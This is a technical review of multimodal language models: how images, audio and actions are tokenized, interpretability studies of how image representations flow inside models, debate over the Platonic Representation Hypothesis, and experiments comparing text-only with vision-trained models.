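Sound can be converted into a sequence of codes in the same way as images. In an early example, described in *Scaling Laws for Generative Mixed-Modal Language Models* (2023), researchers sorted short stretches of speech into 2,000 clusters and trained models on the cluster numbers, image codes and text with a single loss.

Apertus 1.5 is more recent and unusually well documented. Its audio tokenizer takes in 24,000 samples per second and produces one code for every 600 samples, or 40 codes per second. The codebook has 4,096 entries, so each code takes 12 bits and a second of sound takes 480, compared with 384,000 for the original recording if each sample has 16 bits. Many audio tokenizers produce several codes for each moment, which developers have to interleave. Xu and colleagues chose this one because it produces a single stream, which they could feed to the model like text.

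Xu and colleagues started with finished language models of 8 and 70 billion weights and added 131,072 image codes and 4,096 audio codes to the vocabulary. In the first stage of further training, the models predicted text, image codes and audio codes. Much of the data in this stage was images and recordings without accompanying text. A loss computed only on text can't be applied to a photograph without a caption. Predicting image codes lets the model train on the photograph, which they describe as "a text document in a language it has not seen before". They cite a controlled study in which an image-only stage like this improved later image understanding on most groups of tests.

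(The images in this stage had no captions, but their codes may still owe something to language. Xu and colleagues describe the image tokenizer, which they took from Emu3.5, as trained only to reproduce pixels. According to BAAI, its training also included imitating features from SigLIP, a vision network that had learned from images paired with text.)

From the second stage on, Xu and colleagues masked the image and audio codes as targets and trained the models to predict only text. In some training sequences, the audio of one clip is followed by the transcript of the next clip from the same recording, so the model has to predict what a speaker will say next from the sound of what they have just said. The released models have 266,440 entries in their input vocabulary and can take images and audio as input. They can produce only the original text tokens, although they were trained to predict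 images and sounds in the first stage.

### Actions

A robot's movements are also continuous quantities, so developers can turn them into tokens by the same sort of rounding. If they divide a joint's range into 256 intervals and give each interval an entry in the vocabulary, one 8-bit token specifies the joint's position. An arm with seven joints would need seven tokens for each movement, and the loss used for text would apply to all of them.

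Emu3.5 predicts actions at a higher level, as plans in words and pictures. BAAI trained it on 14.1 billion tokens of robot tasks that the team had divided into subtasks such as grasping, pouring or folding. For each subtask, the model predicts a written instruction and a picture of the scene once the subtask is complete. Both are sequences of tokens, so the model can produce them with its ordinary next-token prediction. A real robot would need another system to turn the plan into motor movements.

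Tong and colleagues gave their models actions as input. They wrote navigation movements as text tokens and trained the models to predict what the camera would see afterward, generating the image by flow matching. Predicting the visual result of an action is a different task from choosing the action, even if models for both use "action tokens".

### What frontier developers disclose

Outsiders often cannot tell which of these methods the developers of the most capable models used. Xu and colleagues point out that such models are accessible only through proprietary interfaces, and that even the strongest models with public weights usually come without the data, code and training recipes. People using an interface can see what a system accepts and returns, but not what its developers trained the model to predict.

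A picture in an assistant's response doesn't show how it was made. The language model might have predicted image codes or turned noise into an image by flow matching. It might also have produced only a text description and sent it to a separate image generator, as some of the earlier systems that Zhou and colleagues discuss do. BAAI could compare pictures from Emu3.5 with those from Gemini 2.5 Flash Image, but that comparison cannot show how Google's model made its pictures.

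Descriptions of a model's components are more informative, but they can still omit what the model was trained to predict. In 2024, Lin and colleagues at Meta listed systems from Google and OpenAI among those that combine separate encoders or decoders for different kinds of data. Readers can infer little from this about what the loss covered, and the companies have since replaced those models. Xu and colleagues report that Gemma 4 12B, a 2026 model whose weights Google has released, takes in raw image patches and raw audio without a separate encoder. That description of its inputs doesn't establish what Google trained Gemma to predict, let alone what it trained its proprietary Gemini models to predict.

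Classifying a proprietary model requires knowing which positions counted toward the loss at each stage, how heavily the developers weighted images and sound, and whether they added these at the start or after training on text. Outsiders cannot work out these details from the finished model alone. For example, someone who could only send questions to Apertus 1.5 would see that it takes in images and writes text, much like LLaVA, and would have no reason to suspect that it had also learned to predict images and sound.

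## How images are represented inside the model

Anyone with a model's weights can record the vector at each position after each layer, compare the vectors for a picture with those for words, and block or replace some of the vectors to see how the answer changes. Researchers have used these methods to test whether a model converts a picture into something like words before using it. In most of the models they have examined, image vectors remain at least partly distinguishable from text vectors, even though the model's output depends on the image vectors.

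### Separate vectors, shared weights

Cosine similarity is a common way to compare two vectors. It is 1 if they point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles. Shukor and Cord used it to compare image and text vectors inside their frozen language models. Inside Vicuna, text vectors pointed in roughly the same direction as one another, and so did image vectors, but the two directions were different. The image vectors also changed much less from layer to layer than the text vectors did.

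Vectors this different could still depend on the same weights. To check, Shukor and Cord scored each weight by its size and by how strongly a given kind of input activated it, then kept the top 50% or 70%. They measured the overlap between two selections as the number of weights in both divided by the number in either. The weights selected for two datasets of image questions had an overlap of 0.69, compared with 0.67 for image questions and audio captioning, and 0.65 for image questions and captions without images.

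These figures should be compared with chance, which would give an overlap of about 0.54 for two selections of 70% of the weights and about 0.33 for two of 50%. Each weight's score also depends partly on its size, which is the same for every input, and this raises the overlap further. Swapping the selections is a better test. When Shukor and Cord removed 30% of a captioning model's weights, it did only slightly worse if they chose the remaining weights using another task, or even using sound or plain text.

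They also found that image and text vectors become more similar in deeper layers, although nothing in the training rewards this directly. They call this implicit multimodal alignment and attribute it to the model's architecture. Each layer adds a small change to a running total instead of replacing it. The totals for a picture and its caption start far apart and remain fairly far apart, but the changes the layers make are more alike. The language model was frozen, so the weights that processed the pictures had been trained only on text.

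### The Narrow Gate

A model that learns to predict images from the start might treat them differently. In *The Narrow Gate*, Serra, Ortu and colleagues (2024) compared two such models, Chameleon and Emu3, with four adapted ones. They called a model "native" only if it was trained from scratch and could generate both images and text. BAAI had released separate versions of Emu3 for generating and understanding images, so Serra and colleagues fine-tuned the image-generating version to do both.

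One study measured the median cosine similarity between image and text vectors at each layer, using 10,000 pairs of images and captions. In Chameleon, it stayed below 0.10 throughout. In Emu3, it started at about 0.2 and fell to 0, while in a newer version of LLaVA it started at about the same level and rose to 0.5. The study also clustered the vectors. In Chameleon and Emu3, every cluster contained only image vectors or only text vectors, while many clusters in LLaVA's later layers contained both.

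A picture can affect the words only through attention, the operation that lets each position take in information from earlier positions. Attention gives each earlier position a weight. Serra and colleagues set some of these weights to zero, so that the text could no longer take information directly from those positions. In one condition, they blocked the end-of-image marker, a token placed right after the picture. In another, they blocked the image positions but not the marker. The marker has no picture content of its own, but because it comes after the image, it can collect information from all the image positions and pass it on.

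The table shows CIDEr scores for captioning 2,000 images. A caption scores higher when it shares more informative phrases with captions written by people.

| Model | Started from a finished language model | Trained to predict images | Nothing blocked | Marker blocked | Image positions blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chameleon, 7 billion weights | No | Yes | 0.48 | 0.04 | 0.27 |
| Emu3 | No | Yes | 0.63 | 0.33 | 0.54 |
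| LLaVA | Yes | No | 0.98 | 0.97 | 0.01 |
| Pixtral | Yes | No | 0.68 | 0.68 | 0.01 |
| Janus | Yes | Yes | 0.43 | 0.42 | 0.01 |
| VILA-U | Yes | Yes | 0.61 | 0.61 | 0.02 |

Blocking a single position, the marker, almost completely ruined Chameleon's captions. The caption score of the larger Chameleon, which has 34 billion weights, fell from 0.47 to 0.01. The same change made almost no difference to the adapted models, whose text draws on many image positions. Serra and colleagues call the marker a "narrow gate" for visual information.

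The name suits Chameleon better than Emu3, which kept about half of its captioning score when the marker was blocked. On VQAv2, a set of questions about images, blocking the marker lowered Emu3's score from 0.57 to 0.48, while blocking the image positions lowered it to 0.42, so the image positions mattered more than the marker. Blocking the image positions lowered LLaVA's score on the same questions from 0.80 to 0.00. A model that only lost access to the picture should still guess some answers correctly, as Pixtral did, scoring 0.37. LLaVA's zero suggests that the intervention also disrupted its ability to answer at all, which might partly explain the captioning scores near zero as well.

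A position can receive a lot of attention without supplying much information. In the middle and final layers of the smaller Chameleon, the last image position received 66% to 86% of the text's attention to the image. Its vector revealed almost nothing about the kind of object in the picture, and blocking it lowered the captioning score only to 0.32. The marker received less attention in those layers but mattered much more.

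Serra and colleagues also replaced the marker's vector instead of blocking it. They showed the model a picture of one animal, such as a flamingo, followed by "This animal is a", and replaced the marker's vector with the one from a picture of another animal, such as an owl. This made the second animal more probable than the first in about 90% of cases in Chameleon and about 75% in Emu3, but had no measurable effect in LLaVA. This is stronger evidence than blocking, because a damaged model would be unlikely to name the second animal so reliably.

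The cause of the gate is less clear. Serra and colleagues suggest three factors: training to predict images, training from scratch, and image codes that describe local detail rather than objects. Predicting images is not enough, since Janus and VILA-U also do it but lack the gate. Chameleon and Emu3 share both of the other factors, so the comparison can't separate their effects. Serra and colleagues also didn't test native models that predict only text, like those of Wu and colleagues, or models that generate images by diffusion or flow matching.

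When Serra and colleagues fine-tuned Chameleon and Emu3 on 15,000 examples with the marker blocked, the models learned to use other positions instead and recovered most of their performance.

### How a picture reaches the answer in LLaVA

In LLaVA, the picture affects the answer mostly through the words of the question. In *Cross-modal Information Flow in Multimodal Large Language Models*, Zhang, Yadav and colleagues blocked attention in a few layers at a time in four LLaVA models and measured how much the probability of the right answer fell. They used six types of question, such as whether a door is made of wood or metal, and included only questions the model had answered correctly.

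Their main results are for a version with 40 layers. When they stopped the question from drawing on the picture in roughly the first five layers, the probability fell by about 60% on average. Doing the same around layer 10 caused a second, smaller drop, averaging about 21% for four of the six question types. They had boxes marking the objects each question was about, so they could block those patches separately. The early drop came mainly from blocking the rest of the picture, and the later one mainly from blocking the patches containing the objects.

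In the middle layers, the information moves from the question to the last position before the answer. Blocking that position from drawing on the question reduced the answer's probability by up to about 30%, while blocking it from drawing directly on the picture usually made little difference. For "What is the girl holding?", the question's vectors would therefore take in the whole beach scene first and then the patches around the girl's hand. By the time the model chooses "kite", most of what it uses from the picture is in vectors at word positions.

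In this sense, LLaVA combines the picture with language before answering. But the vector at "holding" then represents more than the word, because it also depends on the picture.

### Reading words from the vectors

The logit lens applies a language model's final layer, which produces the vocabulary scores, to vectors from earlier layers. Zhang and colleagues used it at the last position before the answer. Around the middle layers, the probability of the correct word in lowercase rose from near zero to between 20% and 70%, depending on the type of question. In later layers it fell again, and the capitalized form became the more probable of the two. The model seems to have determined the answer first and its capitalization afterward.

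The same method works at the image positions. Shukor and Cord found that image vectors and text vectors produced different distributions over the vocabulary, with some overlap. This is evidence that the model doesn't fully translate images into words, though it may translate them partially. Serra and colleagues, summarizing earlier research on models that output only text, report that the vectors at an object's location come to encode words for that object in deeper layers.

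If a patch showing part of a kite yields "kite" as its most probable word, the vector has a component that the final layer associates with "kite". The vector may also represent the curve of an edge or an exact shade of red, for which the vocabulary has no single entry. Decoding also returns a word for any vector, because softmax always divides the whole probability among the entries. Even when the word is correct, the model might not use that information to produce its answer. To test this, researchers have to change the vector and see whether the answer changes, as Serra and colleagues did with the animals.

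### The Platonic Representation Hypothesis

All these experiments examine models that receive images, so they can't show how much visual structure a language model might learn from text alone. Another approach is to compare a model trained only on text with one trained only on images. If the two represent the world in similar ways, text may already supply part of the structure that images would add.

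Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) propose in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* that neural networks trained on different data, with different objectives, are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. The name comes from Plato's allegory of the cave, in which prisoners see only the shadows of real things, which here correspond to pictures and text.

Researchers can compare two separately trained models by checking whether items that are similar in one are also similar in the other. They can't compare the models' vectors directly, since the vectors may have different lengths and their individual numbers have no shared meaning. Huh and colleagues explain that if a text model and a vision model are aligned, the words "apple" and "orange" should be about as similar in the text model as pictures of the two fruits are in the vision model.

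Their main measure is based on which items are nearest to each other. In the invented example below, each model represents each of four items as a single number, and the nearest item is the one with the closest number.

| Item | Number for the picture | Nearest picture | Number for the caption | Nearest caption |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apple | 1.0 | Orange | 1.0 | Orange |
| Orange | 1.4 | Apple | 1.3 | Apple |
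| Balloon | 2.0 | Orange | 4.5 | Kite |
| Kite | 3.0 | Balloon | 4.0 | Balloon |

The models agree on three of the four items, so the score is 0.75. They disagree about the balloon, which the vision model places near another round object and the text model near another thing that flies. With more items, researchers compare the k nearest neighbors of each:

score = average over items of (number of shared neighbors / k)

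Unrelated models would still score k / (n − 1) on average, where n is the number of items. This is 1/3 in the example, so 0.75 is less impressive than it looks.

Huh and colleagues took 1,024 captioned pictures from Wikipedia and compared each caption's 10 nearest neighbors in language models with the matching picture's 10 nearest neighbors in vision models. The better a language model was at predicting text, the more its neighbors tended to match those of the vision models. The highest score was about 0.16, meaning the models shared on average between one and two of the ten neighbors, while chance would give roughly 0.01. Huh and colleagues left open whether the remaining gap is noise or a real difference. *The Wittgensteinian Representation Hypothesis* (2026) reports average neighbor scores of 0.56 between language models and 0.50 between vision models, though in a different experiment.

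### Why separate models might converge

Huh and colleagues also give a mathematical argument for an idealized world. Consider a model that learns to tell observations that occur close together from random pairs. Under certain conditions, the similarity it gives two observations a and b is

similarity(a, b) = log [P(a | b) / P(a)] + constant

P(a) is how often a occurs overall, and P(a | b) is how often it occurs near b. If kites make up 1% of all observations but 8% of those near a beach, the ratio P(a | b) / P(a) is 8 and its natural logarithm is 2.08. If every event in the world produces exactly one picture and one description, these ratios are the same for pictures and for text. An image model and a text model then learn the same similarities without sharing data.

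Real pictures and text don't match one to one. "The girl holds a kite" describes countless photographs, and no photograph conveys a belief in freedom of speech, an example Huh and colleagues discuss. They expect the amount of information that pictures and text share to limit how closely the models can agree. In line with this, they found higher agreement scores with more detailed captions.

The argument also concerns a different training objective from next-token prediction. *Proving and Improving the Platonic Representation Hypothesis with JEPAs* (2026) extends the theory and calls next-token prediction an inefficient way to reach alignment. Its text encoder, with 109 million weights, aligned better than language models 660 times larger. Some of the disagreement between language and vision models may therefore come from how language models are trained rather than from what text leaves out.

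### How much of the similarity is real

*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) identifies two reasons similarity scores can be high that have nothing to do with learning about the world. First, with a fixed number of items, many measures give higher scores to models with longer vectors, even if the models are unrelated. Second, researchers commonly compare every layer of one model with every layer of another and report only the highest score. If one model has 32 layers and the other has 24, that score is the highest of 768, and deeper models provide even more chances for a high score.

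Gröger and colleagues shuffled the pairs of pictures and captions and recalculated the scores to set a threshold for chance. After this correction, the trend toward convergence largely disappeared for measures of overall arrangement. Agreement remained on which items are neighbors, but not on how far apart they are. A result in *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) points to a similar problem. On a common measure of overall similarity, language models with random weights scored higher with each other (0.864) than trained models did (0.612).

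The surviving agreement may also be coarse. With only 1,024 items, the ten nearest neighbors of a picture of a car may just be the other vehicles. Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026), in *Back into Plato's Cave*, increased the number of items to 15 million, which gave each item much closer neighbors. The score between a vision model and a language model fell from 0.135 to 0.008. The nearest neighbor might now be a car seen from the same angle in the vision model, and a caption about the same make of car in the language model.

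A larger collection makes the test harder for any pair of models, so the fall alone would prove little. But two vision models or two language models still scored between 0.35 and 0.62 there. When Koepke and colleagues instead compared the nearest 1% of items, agreement between vision and language stayed stable as the collection grew. These results are good evidence that vision and language models share broad categories, and that their closest neighbors differ for reasons other than the size of the test.

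Better captions closed only part of the gap. Koepke and colleagues tested captions of up to 500 words for photographs in ImageNet, a collection sorted into 1,000 classes. The gains leveled off at 100 to 250 words. Agreement on the complete ordering of distances reached 51–58% of the level between vision models. Within single classes it reached 77–85%, which does not fit well with their conclusion that the models disagree mainly about fine detail. *Seeing Through Words, Speaking Through Pixels* (2025) also argues for finer agreement, reporting that the shared structure reflects subtle distinctions that people make.

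Researchers also disagree about whether the trend is continuing. Koepke and colleagues tested 55 language models and found that alignment leveled off among recent ones when they ranked the models by reasoning and knowledge tests, but that the trend partly continued when they used tests closer to text prediction. *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?* (2026) finds that the trend persists for newer models if the captions are clean and informative enough, but that agreement between vision and language remains well below agreement within either.

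Even a perfect score would show only that two models arrange the tested items in the same way, not that the language model can use this arrangement to answer a question. It also wouldn't show what the language model would have learned from images, because finding that out requires training it on them.

### Visual structure learned from text

Researchers have found specific visual structure in models trained on text, including the relationships between colors. Abdou and colleagues found that distances between color words in a language model resemble the distances people perceive between the colors. Huh and colleagues repeated this experiment, then built a second set of color representations from how often colors occur together in photographs. The second set arranged the colors in roughly the same way as the language model. People write about colors in ways that reflect how they see them, and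 a model can recover some of that structure from the writing.

Language models can also learn something about shapes from text alone. Huh and colleagues describe a 2024 study in which Sharma and colleagues asked language models trained only on text to write code that draws pictures. A vision model trained on the resulting images learned reasonably good visual representations. This tests more than a similarity score does, because the language models had to produce visual structure that another system could learn from. But "only text" can include a lot of code that specifies shapes, positions and colors, so the result doesn't show that language models could learn this from ordinary descriptions.

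Huh and colleagues argue that, if the hypothesis is right, language models should acquire some grounding in the visual world without any images, and the main advantage of paired images and text might be that models learn from fewer examples. The hypothesis also implies that images should help train a better language model, since images and text carry information about the same world. But a text-only model used for comparison would already have some visual structure, so an experiment could detect only what the images add to it.

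## Comparisons of text-only and vision-trained models up to 2025

Researchers began testing whether images improve a model's language years before the experiments of 2026. Their models were small by current standards, and many did not predict the next token. Google's BERT, for example, learns to fill in hidden words in a sentence using the words on both sides. Vision-trained models did better than text-only models in some of the early comparisons and worse in others, but most of the models compared also differed in ways other than access to images.

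### Images as labels for ordinary text

Some of the most consistent gains come from *Vokenization* (Tan and Bansal, 2020). Tan and Bansal wanted to combine images with ordinary prose, because captions are short and scarce. The captioned datasets of the time contained about 120 million tokens, compared with 3.3 billion in BERT's training text. But most ordinary prose doesn't describe anything visible. Tan and Bansal estimated that only about 28% of the tokens in English Wikipedia are words with an obvious visual counterpart, such as "cat" or "clock".

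Their solution was to assign an image to every token anyway. They trained a matching program on captioned photographs, then used it to choose one of 50,000 images for each token in Wikipedia, taking the rest of the sentence into account. They called the chosen image a "voken". In "The girl holds a kite", the voken for "kite" might be a photograph of a kite, and the one for "holds" a photograph of a hand. The language model reads only the text, but it has to fill in hidden words and also predict which image belongs to each token. Its loss is the sum of the two:

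L = L_text + L_voken

Tan and Bansal trained BERT and RoBERTa, a variant of BERT, on the same Wikipedia text with and without the second loss. They adjusted the number of training steps to allow for the extra computation that vokens require. After training, they fine-tuned every model on seven written tasks, including answering questions about a passage and judging whether one sentence follows from another.

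| Model | Average score, text only | Average score, text and vokens |
|---|---|---|
| BERT, 6 layers | 75.6 | 76.8 |
| BERT, 12 layers | 79.4 | 82.1 |
| RoBERTa, 6 layers | 70.2 | 72.6 |
| RoBERTa, 12 layers | 77.6 | 80.6 |

Vokens helped in all four cases. The gain for the larger BERT is probably a little inflated, because its text-only version scored 83.2 on the QQP task, where the smaller BERT scored 87.1 after training on much less text. Without QQP, the average gain falls from 2.7 points to about 2.3.

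The gain may not have come from vision. The language model never processes a picture. Each voken is given to it as one of 50,000 labels, so it can learn only which tokens tend to share a label. The matching program chose those labels using a pretrained BERT, which had been trained on a large collection of books as well as Wikipedia. The labels could therefore pass on some of what that BERT had learned from text.

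Tan and Bansal also tried choosing images from word counts in captions, without BERT. On four of the tasks, this method averaged 85.3, compared with 85.0 for text alone and 88.0 for vokens. But word counts ignore the rest of the sentence, which could also explain the poor result. Labels taken from BERT without images would be a better control.

### Knowledge of how things look

General language tasks may be a poor test of how images affect language models. Hagström and Johansson (2022), in *What do Models Learn From Training on More Than Text?*, reasoned that images should first teach basic visual facts, which people rarely write down. Writers seldom mention that a banana is yellow but may well mention a blue one, a tendency researchers call reporting bias.

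One comparison used two written tests. In Memory Colors, the model picks the usual color of each of 109 objects from a list of 11. Visual Property Norms covers 6,541 visual features that people had listed for everyday things. For example, 29 of the 30 people asked about ferns said they are green, and 17 of the 30 asked about cherries said they have a stalk.

The comparison covered four models trained on images and text, and four versions of BERT trained only on text. Three of the BERT versions had trained on the text from the multimodal models' data, such as captions and questions about images, which makes them much better baselines than an ordinary BERT.

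The multimodal model CLIP-BERT came first on Memory Colors, but this version had an unusual advantage because it could generate visual features from a written question. A text-only BERT came second, ahead of the multimodal models LXMERT and VisualBERT. On Visual Property Norms, the best text-only model nearly matched the best multimodal one. Hagström and Johansson concluded that there was no significant difference between models trained with images and those trained on visual text alone. Training on such text greatly improved BERT's scores, so a comparison with ordinary BERT would have overstated the benefit of training on images.

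The null result has its own weaknesses. Scores varied a lot with the wording of the questions, and LXMERT normally requires an image, so the test used it without the visual part of its network. The multimodal models may have learned more than a test without images could measure.

*Is BERT Blind?* (Alper, Fiman and Averbuch-Elor, 2023) found a much larger difference. It compared nine text-only models with the text-processing parts of three models trained on images and captions (CLIP, an open-source version called OpenCLIP, and FLAVA), using tasks that require visual knowledge and tasks that don't.

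| Written task | Best text-only model | Three vision-trained models |
|---|---|---|
| Usual colors of objects | 0.490 | 0.843–0.941 |
| Colors of 15 fruits and vegetables | 0.467 | 0.800 |
| Shapes of 109 things | 0.587 | 0.798–0.853 |
| Concreteness of nouns (correlation with human ratings) | 0.461 | 0.603–0.634 |
| Missing verb, ten choices | 0.914 | 0.116–0.211 |
| Positive or negative film review | 0.703 | 0.519–0.560 |

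Vision-trained models did far better on the visual tasks and scored close to chance on the other two. But Alper and colleagues tested them differently. BERT can fill in a blank directly and CLIP can't, so they devised a method they call Stroop probing. For "A picture of a ___ banana", they put each color into the blank, compared the resulting vector with the vector for the unfilled sentence, and took the color that changed the vector least as the model's answer.

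Three of the text-only models were also tested this way, and they scored only 0.064 to 0.237 on missing verbs. CLIP's poor result on that task is therefore mostly due to the test, and is weak evidence that training on images harms general language ability. There is stronger evidence that vision-trained models do better on visual knowledge. The same three text-only models scored no more than 0.216 on the usual colors of objects, and the concreteness scores in the table all come from the same method, Stroop probing.

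Captions are a more serious alternative explanation, because CLIP learned from a huge collection of them and BERT did not. Alper and colleagues examined the captions used to train OpenCLIP and argued that they can't be the main reason for the advantage, because reporting bias affects them too. That makes the visual explanation more plausible, but it doesn't replace a comparison with a text-only model trained on the same captions. In Hagström and Johansson's work, a baseline of that kind nearly closed the gap.

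### Learning words from little data

Children learn language from far less text than a language model does, and they can see what people are talking about. Images might therefore matter most when text is scarce. Zhuang, Fedorenko and Andreas (2023) tested this in *Visual Grounding Helps Learn Word Meanings in Low-Data Regimes*, using training sets of 4,300 to 2.1 million captioned photographs (100,000 to 50 million tokens of text).

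The text-only and vision-trained models learned from the same captions, so this design avoids the caption problem. The text-only models were small versions of GPT-2, an early next-token predictor. The vision-trained models used image features from a vision network trained on photographs alone, with no text. One group received these features before the caption and predicted the caption's words, much as LLaVA does. Another learned to match captions with images, as CLIP does.

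Zhuang and colleagues also trained models on single words. They split captions such as "The girl holds a kite" into separate words and used each word as a label for the photograph. This removed word order and sentence context, so the models could learn the meaning of "kite" only from the images.

With little data, the single-word models did better than text-only ones at judging how closely words are related and at predicting features of things, such as the large size of elephants. CLIP's matching method worked best. By 50 million tokens, the text-only models had caught up or moved ahead. The single-word models did worse on parts of speech and on relations such as synonyms and opposites. They were also worse at judging how verbs are related, possibly because a still photograph contains little information about an action.

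Combining images with whole captions didn't bring the advantages of both. The models that predicted captions from images performed much like the text-only ones and made nearly the same judgments about which words are related. They seem to have learned word meanings mostly from the surrounding words, even though they also had the images. None of the vision-trained models was clearly better than its text-only counterpart at recognizing that "Wear your shoes" is more likely than "Eat your shoes".

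This is good evidence that the benefit of images can disappear as the amount of text increases, since the captions were the same and the main experiments used four training runs per condition. The evidence applies most directly to captions. A caption already describes its photograph, so the image may add less than it would to ordinary prose.

Even the single-word results may not depend only on what the images show. Image features from a vision network with random weights gave better than trivial results, although features from trained networks did better. Words from the same caption share an image, so arbitrary features can reveal which words occur together.

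Amariucai and Warstadt (2024), in *Acquiring Linguistic Knowledge from Multimodal Input*, used more varied text. Their study was an entry in the BabyLM Challenge, which limits training text to 100 million words, roughly the most a child hears while learning a language. They trained FLAVA from scratch on Wikipedia text and images, and kept a text-only task so that the model wouldn't lose its language ability. They chose FLAVA partly because its developers had reported that multimodal training improved its language.

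The table shows average scores on GLUE and SuperGLUE, which test language understanding, and BLiMP, which tests whether a model prefers grammatical sentences.

| Images | Understanding, 10M words | Grammar, 10M words | Understanding, 100M words | Grammar, 100M words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 65.49 | 63.96 | 70.42 | 71.32 |
| 40,000 | 64.68 | 63.98 | 69.24 | 70.45 |
| 400,000 | 65.17 | 63.31 | 68.90 | 71.90 |
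| 4 million | 65.76 | 64.53 | 69.07 | 70.93 |

Training on images gave no consistent benefit. Most differences were about a point or less, and each condition had only one training run, so the differences could easily be due to chance. The clearest pattern was that pseudo-perplexity, a version of perplexity for models that fill in blanks, got worse as the number of images increased.

Amariucai and Warstadt also checked whether their models had learned to connect words with pictures. The models chose the right caption for a photograph from 1,000 options about 0.1% of the time, which is chance. A version of FLAVA trained on a larger dataset scored 32%. The experiment shows that adding images to the training data doesn't automatically help, but it is a weak test of whether grounding helps, because these models had apparently not acquired any.

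### Introducing images during pretraining

By 2025, researchers could run similar comparisons on models trained on trillions of tokens. In *Should VLMs Be Pre-trained with Image Data?*, Keh, Mercat and colleagues (2025) trained 300 vision-language models (VLMs), mostly to find out when in training to introduce images. Their main experiments used a language model with 1.4 billion weights and a training run of 4.3 trillion text tokens. They took copies saved at different points in that run and trained each on another 28 billion tokens, typically 90% text and 10% captioned images. They then fine-tuned the models on LLaVA's data. As in LLaVA, the loss covered only text.

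For vision, the best time to add images was 80% of the way through text training, which improved results on six visual tasks by an average of 2% over adding them to the finished language model. The text scores below are the average number of percentage points above random guessing on a set of written tests.

| Training | Text score |
|---|---|
| Text only, 80% complete | 25.73 |
| The 80% copy, after 28 billion more tokens including images | 21.26 |
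| The same model, after fine-tuning on LLaVA's data | 15.44 |
| Text only, 100% complete | 29.67 |

The 8-point gap between the fully trained text model (29.67) and the model with images (21.26) does not show that images lowered the score, because the text model read another 860 billion tokens of text after the 80% mark, while the model with images received only 28 billion more tokens in total.

The drop from 25.73 to 21.26 is a fairer measure, though about 70% of it comes from PubMedQA, a test of biomedical questions, where the score fell from 66.2 to 38.6. The score on law exam questions rose from 19.4 to 27.7. Fine-tuning caused a broader decline, including a fall from 72.3 to 59.3 on easy school science questions.

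Keh and colleagues also varied the share of images while keeping the extra training at 28 billion tokens. In models trained from the 80% copy, a small share of images slightly improved the text scores, and larger shares lowered them. This is nearly a comparison of training with and without images, but they then fine-tuned every model on LLaVA's images, including the one that had seen none before. Because the total was fixed, models given more images also got less text.

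When they trained from scratch, adding images lowered both the visual and the text scores. They suggest that a model needs a period of training on language alone. That may be true of short training runs, but the models trained from scratch received only 28 billion tokens before fine-tuning, whereas the 80% copy had already been trained on 3.44 trillion. The models therefore differed in how much text they were trained on as well as in when images were added. In the Kimi Team's experiment, which kept the total number of tokens fixed, the models that received images from the start had slightly better text scores.

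### Comparisons with human ratings of concepts

A model can answer a question about kites correctly and still represent kites differently from how people do. In a 2025 study in *Nature Human Behaviour*, Qihui Xu and colleagues compared how people and models rate words, using two existing collections of human ratings, the Glasgow norms and the Lancaster norms.

The Glasgow norms cover 5,553 English words and mostly concern properties not tied to a particular sense, such as how positive or exciting a word is. The Lancaster norms cover about 40,000 words. *Does Conceptual Representation Require Embodiment?* (2023), which uses both collections, reports that 3,500 people contributed to the Lancaster ratings. They rated how strongly they experience each concept through six senses, including the sense of the body's internal state, and through actions with five parts of the body. *How does fine-tuning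 improve sensorimotor representations in large language models?* (2026) describes a scale from 0 (no experience) to 5 (strong experience).

Researchers usually get comparable ratings from a model by adapting the instructions that people received and asking it for a number. They can then calculate the correlation between the model's ratings and people's. Suppose people give "kite", "beach" and "justice" average scores of 3.8, 1.2 and 0.4 for the hands and arms. A model that answers 3, 1 and 0 would have a very high correlation, although all its ratings are too low.

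Qihui Xu and colleagues found that models matched people most closely on non-sensory dimensions, less on sensory ones and least on motor ones. Models with visual training were closer to people on dimensions related to vision. These results fit the idea that text conveys emotion well and bodily experience poorly, and that images supply some of what is missing. In a commentary on the study, *Refining the multimodality of semantic representations*, Ciaccio and Rinaldi (2025) argue that language models can help researchers separate the contributions of language and the senses.

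The pictures shown to human raters may explain at least part of the motor result more simply. *Psycholinguistic Word Features* (2025) left out the motor ratings because the people who gave them saw pictures of the relevant body parts, which a text-only model can't receive.

Low agreement also doesn't prove that a model needs sensory input. *Contextualized sensorimotor norms* describes a later experiment in which fine-tuning on some of the human ratings substantially improved the models' ratings. Those ratings are words and numbers, so the improvement didn't require images. Before fine-tuning, the models may have lacked the information, or they may have had it but used the scale differently from people.

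### Confounds

The most common problem in these comparisons is that the models were trained on different text. Tan and Bansal trained one BERT on captions and another on the same amount of Wikipedia text. On a test of judging whether a passage answers a question, the caption model scored 60.6 and the Wikipedia model 77.9. Training on captions can therefore make a vision-trained model look worse at general language, though it can also make the model look better on questions about colors and shapes.

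Even the style of the captions matters. Keh and colleagues compared a large image collection with a version whose captions a model had rewritten. The visual scores were almost the same, at 46.0 and 46.1, but the text scores were 11.7 and 15.0. This confound weakens the positive result from Alper and colleagues and makes the text scores from Keh and colleagues hard to attribute to images. It has little bearing on Zhuang and colleagues, who used the same captions throughout. (Tong and colleagues later measured the effect of caption text separately.)

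Model size is a smaller problem for most of the studies. CLIP's text encoder has 63 million weights and beat a version of BERT with 340 million on the visual tasks, so size can't explain its advantage. In Amariucai and Warstadt's experiment, the models trained with images had additional encoders during training, which might have helped them for reasons unrelated to vision. Amariucai and Warstadt suggested replacing the images with random noise as a control, which is similar to the October 2026 experiment with blank images.

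A language model adapted to images can forget some of what it learned from text, which can make training on images look harmful or hide its benefit. Tan and Bansal tested VL-BERT and VisualBERT, two models made by adapting BERT to images. On judging whether one sentence follows from another, VL-BERT scored 82.9 and VisualBERT 82.4, against 82.4 for BERT. Using random noise to change BERT's weights by about as much as the visual training had gave 82.3. Visual training had therefore affected the two models' language hardly more than noise would. Oscar, whose weights had moved further from BERT's, scored 77.3.

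This weakens negative and null results for adapted models, including Hagström and Johansson's results for VisualBERT, and it probably accounts for some of the decline Keh and colleagues saw after fine-tuning. It can't explain the results of Zhuang and colleagues or Amariucai and Warstadt, who trained their language models from scratch.

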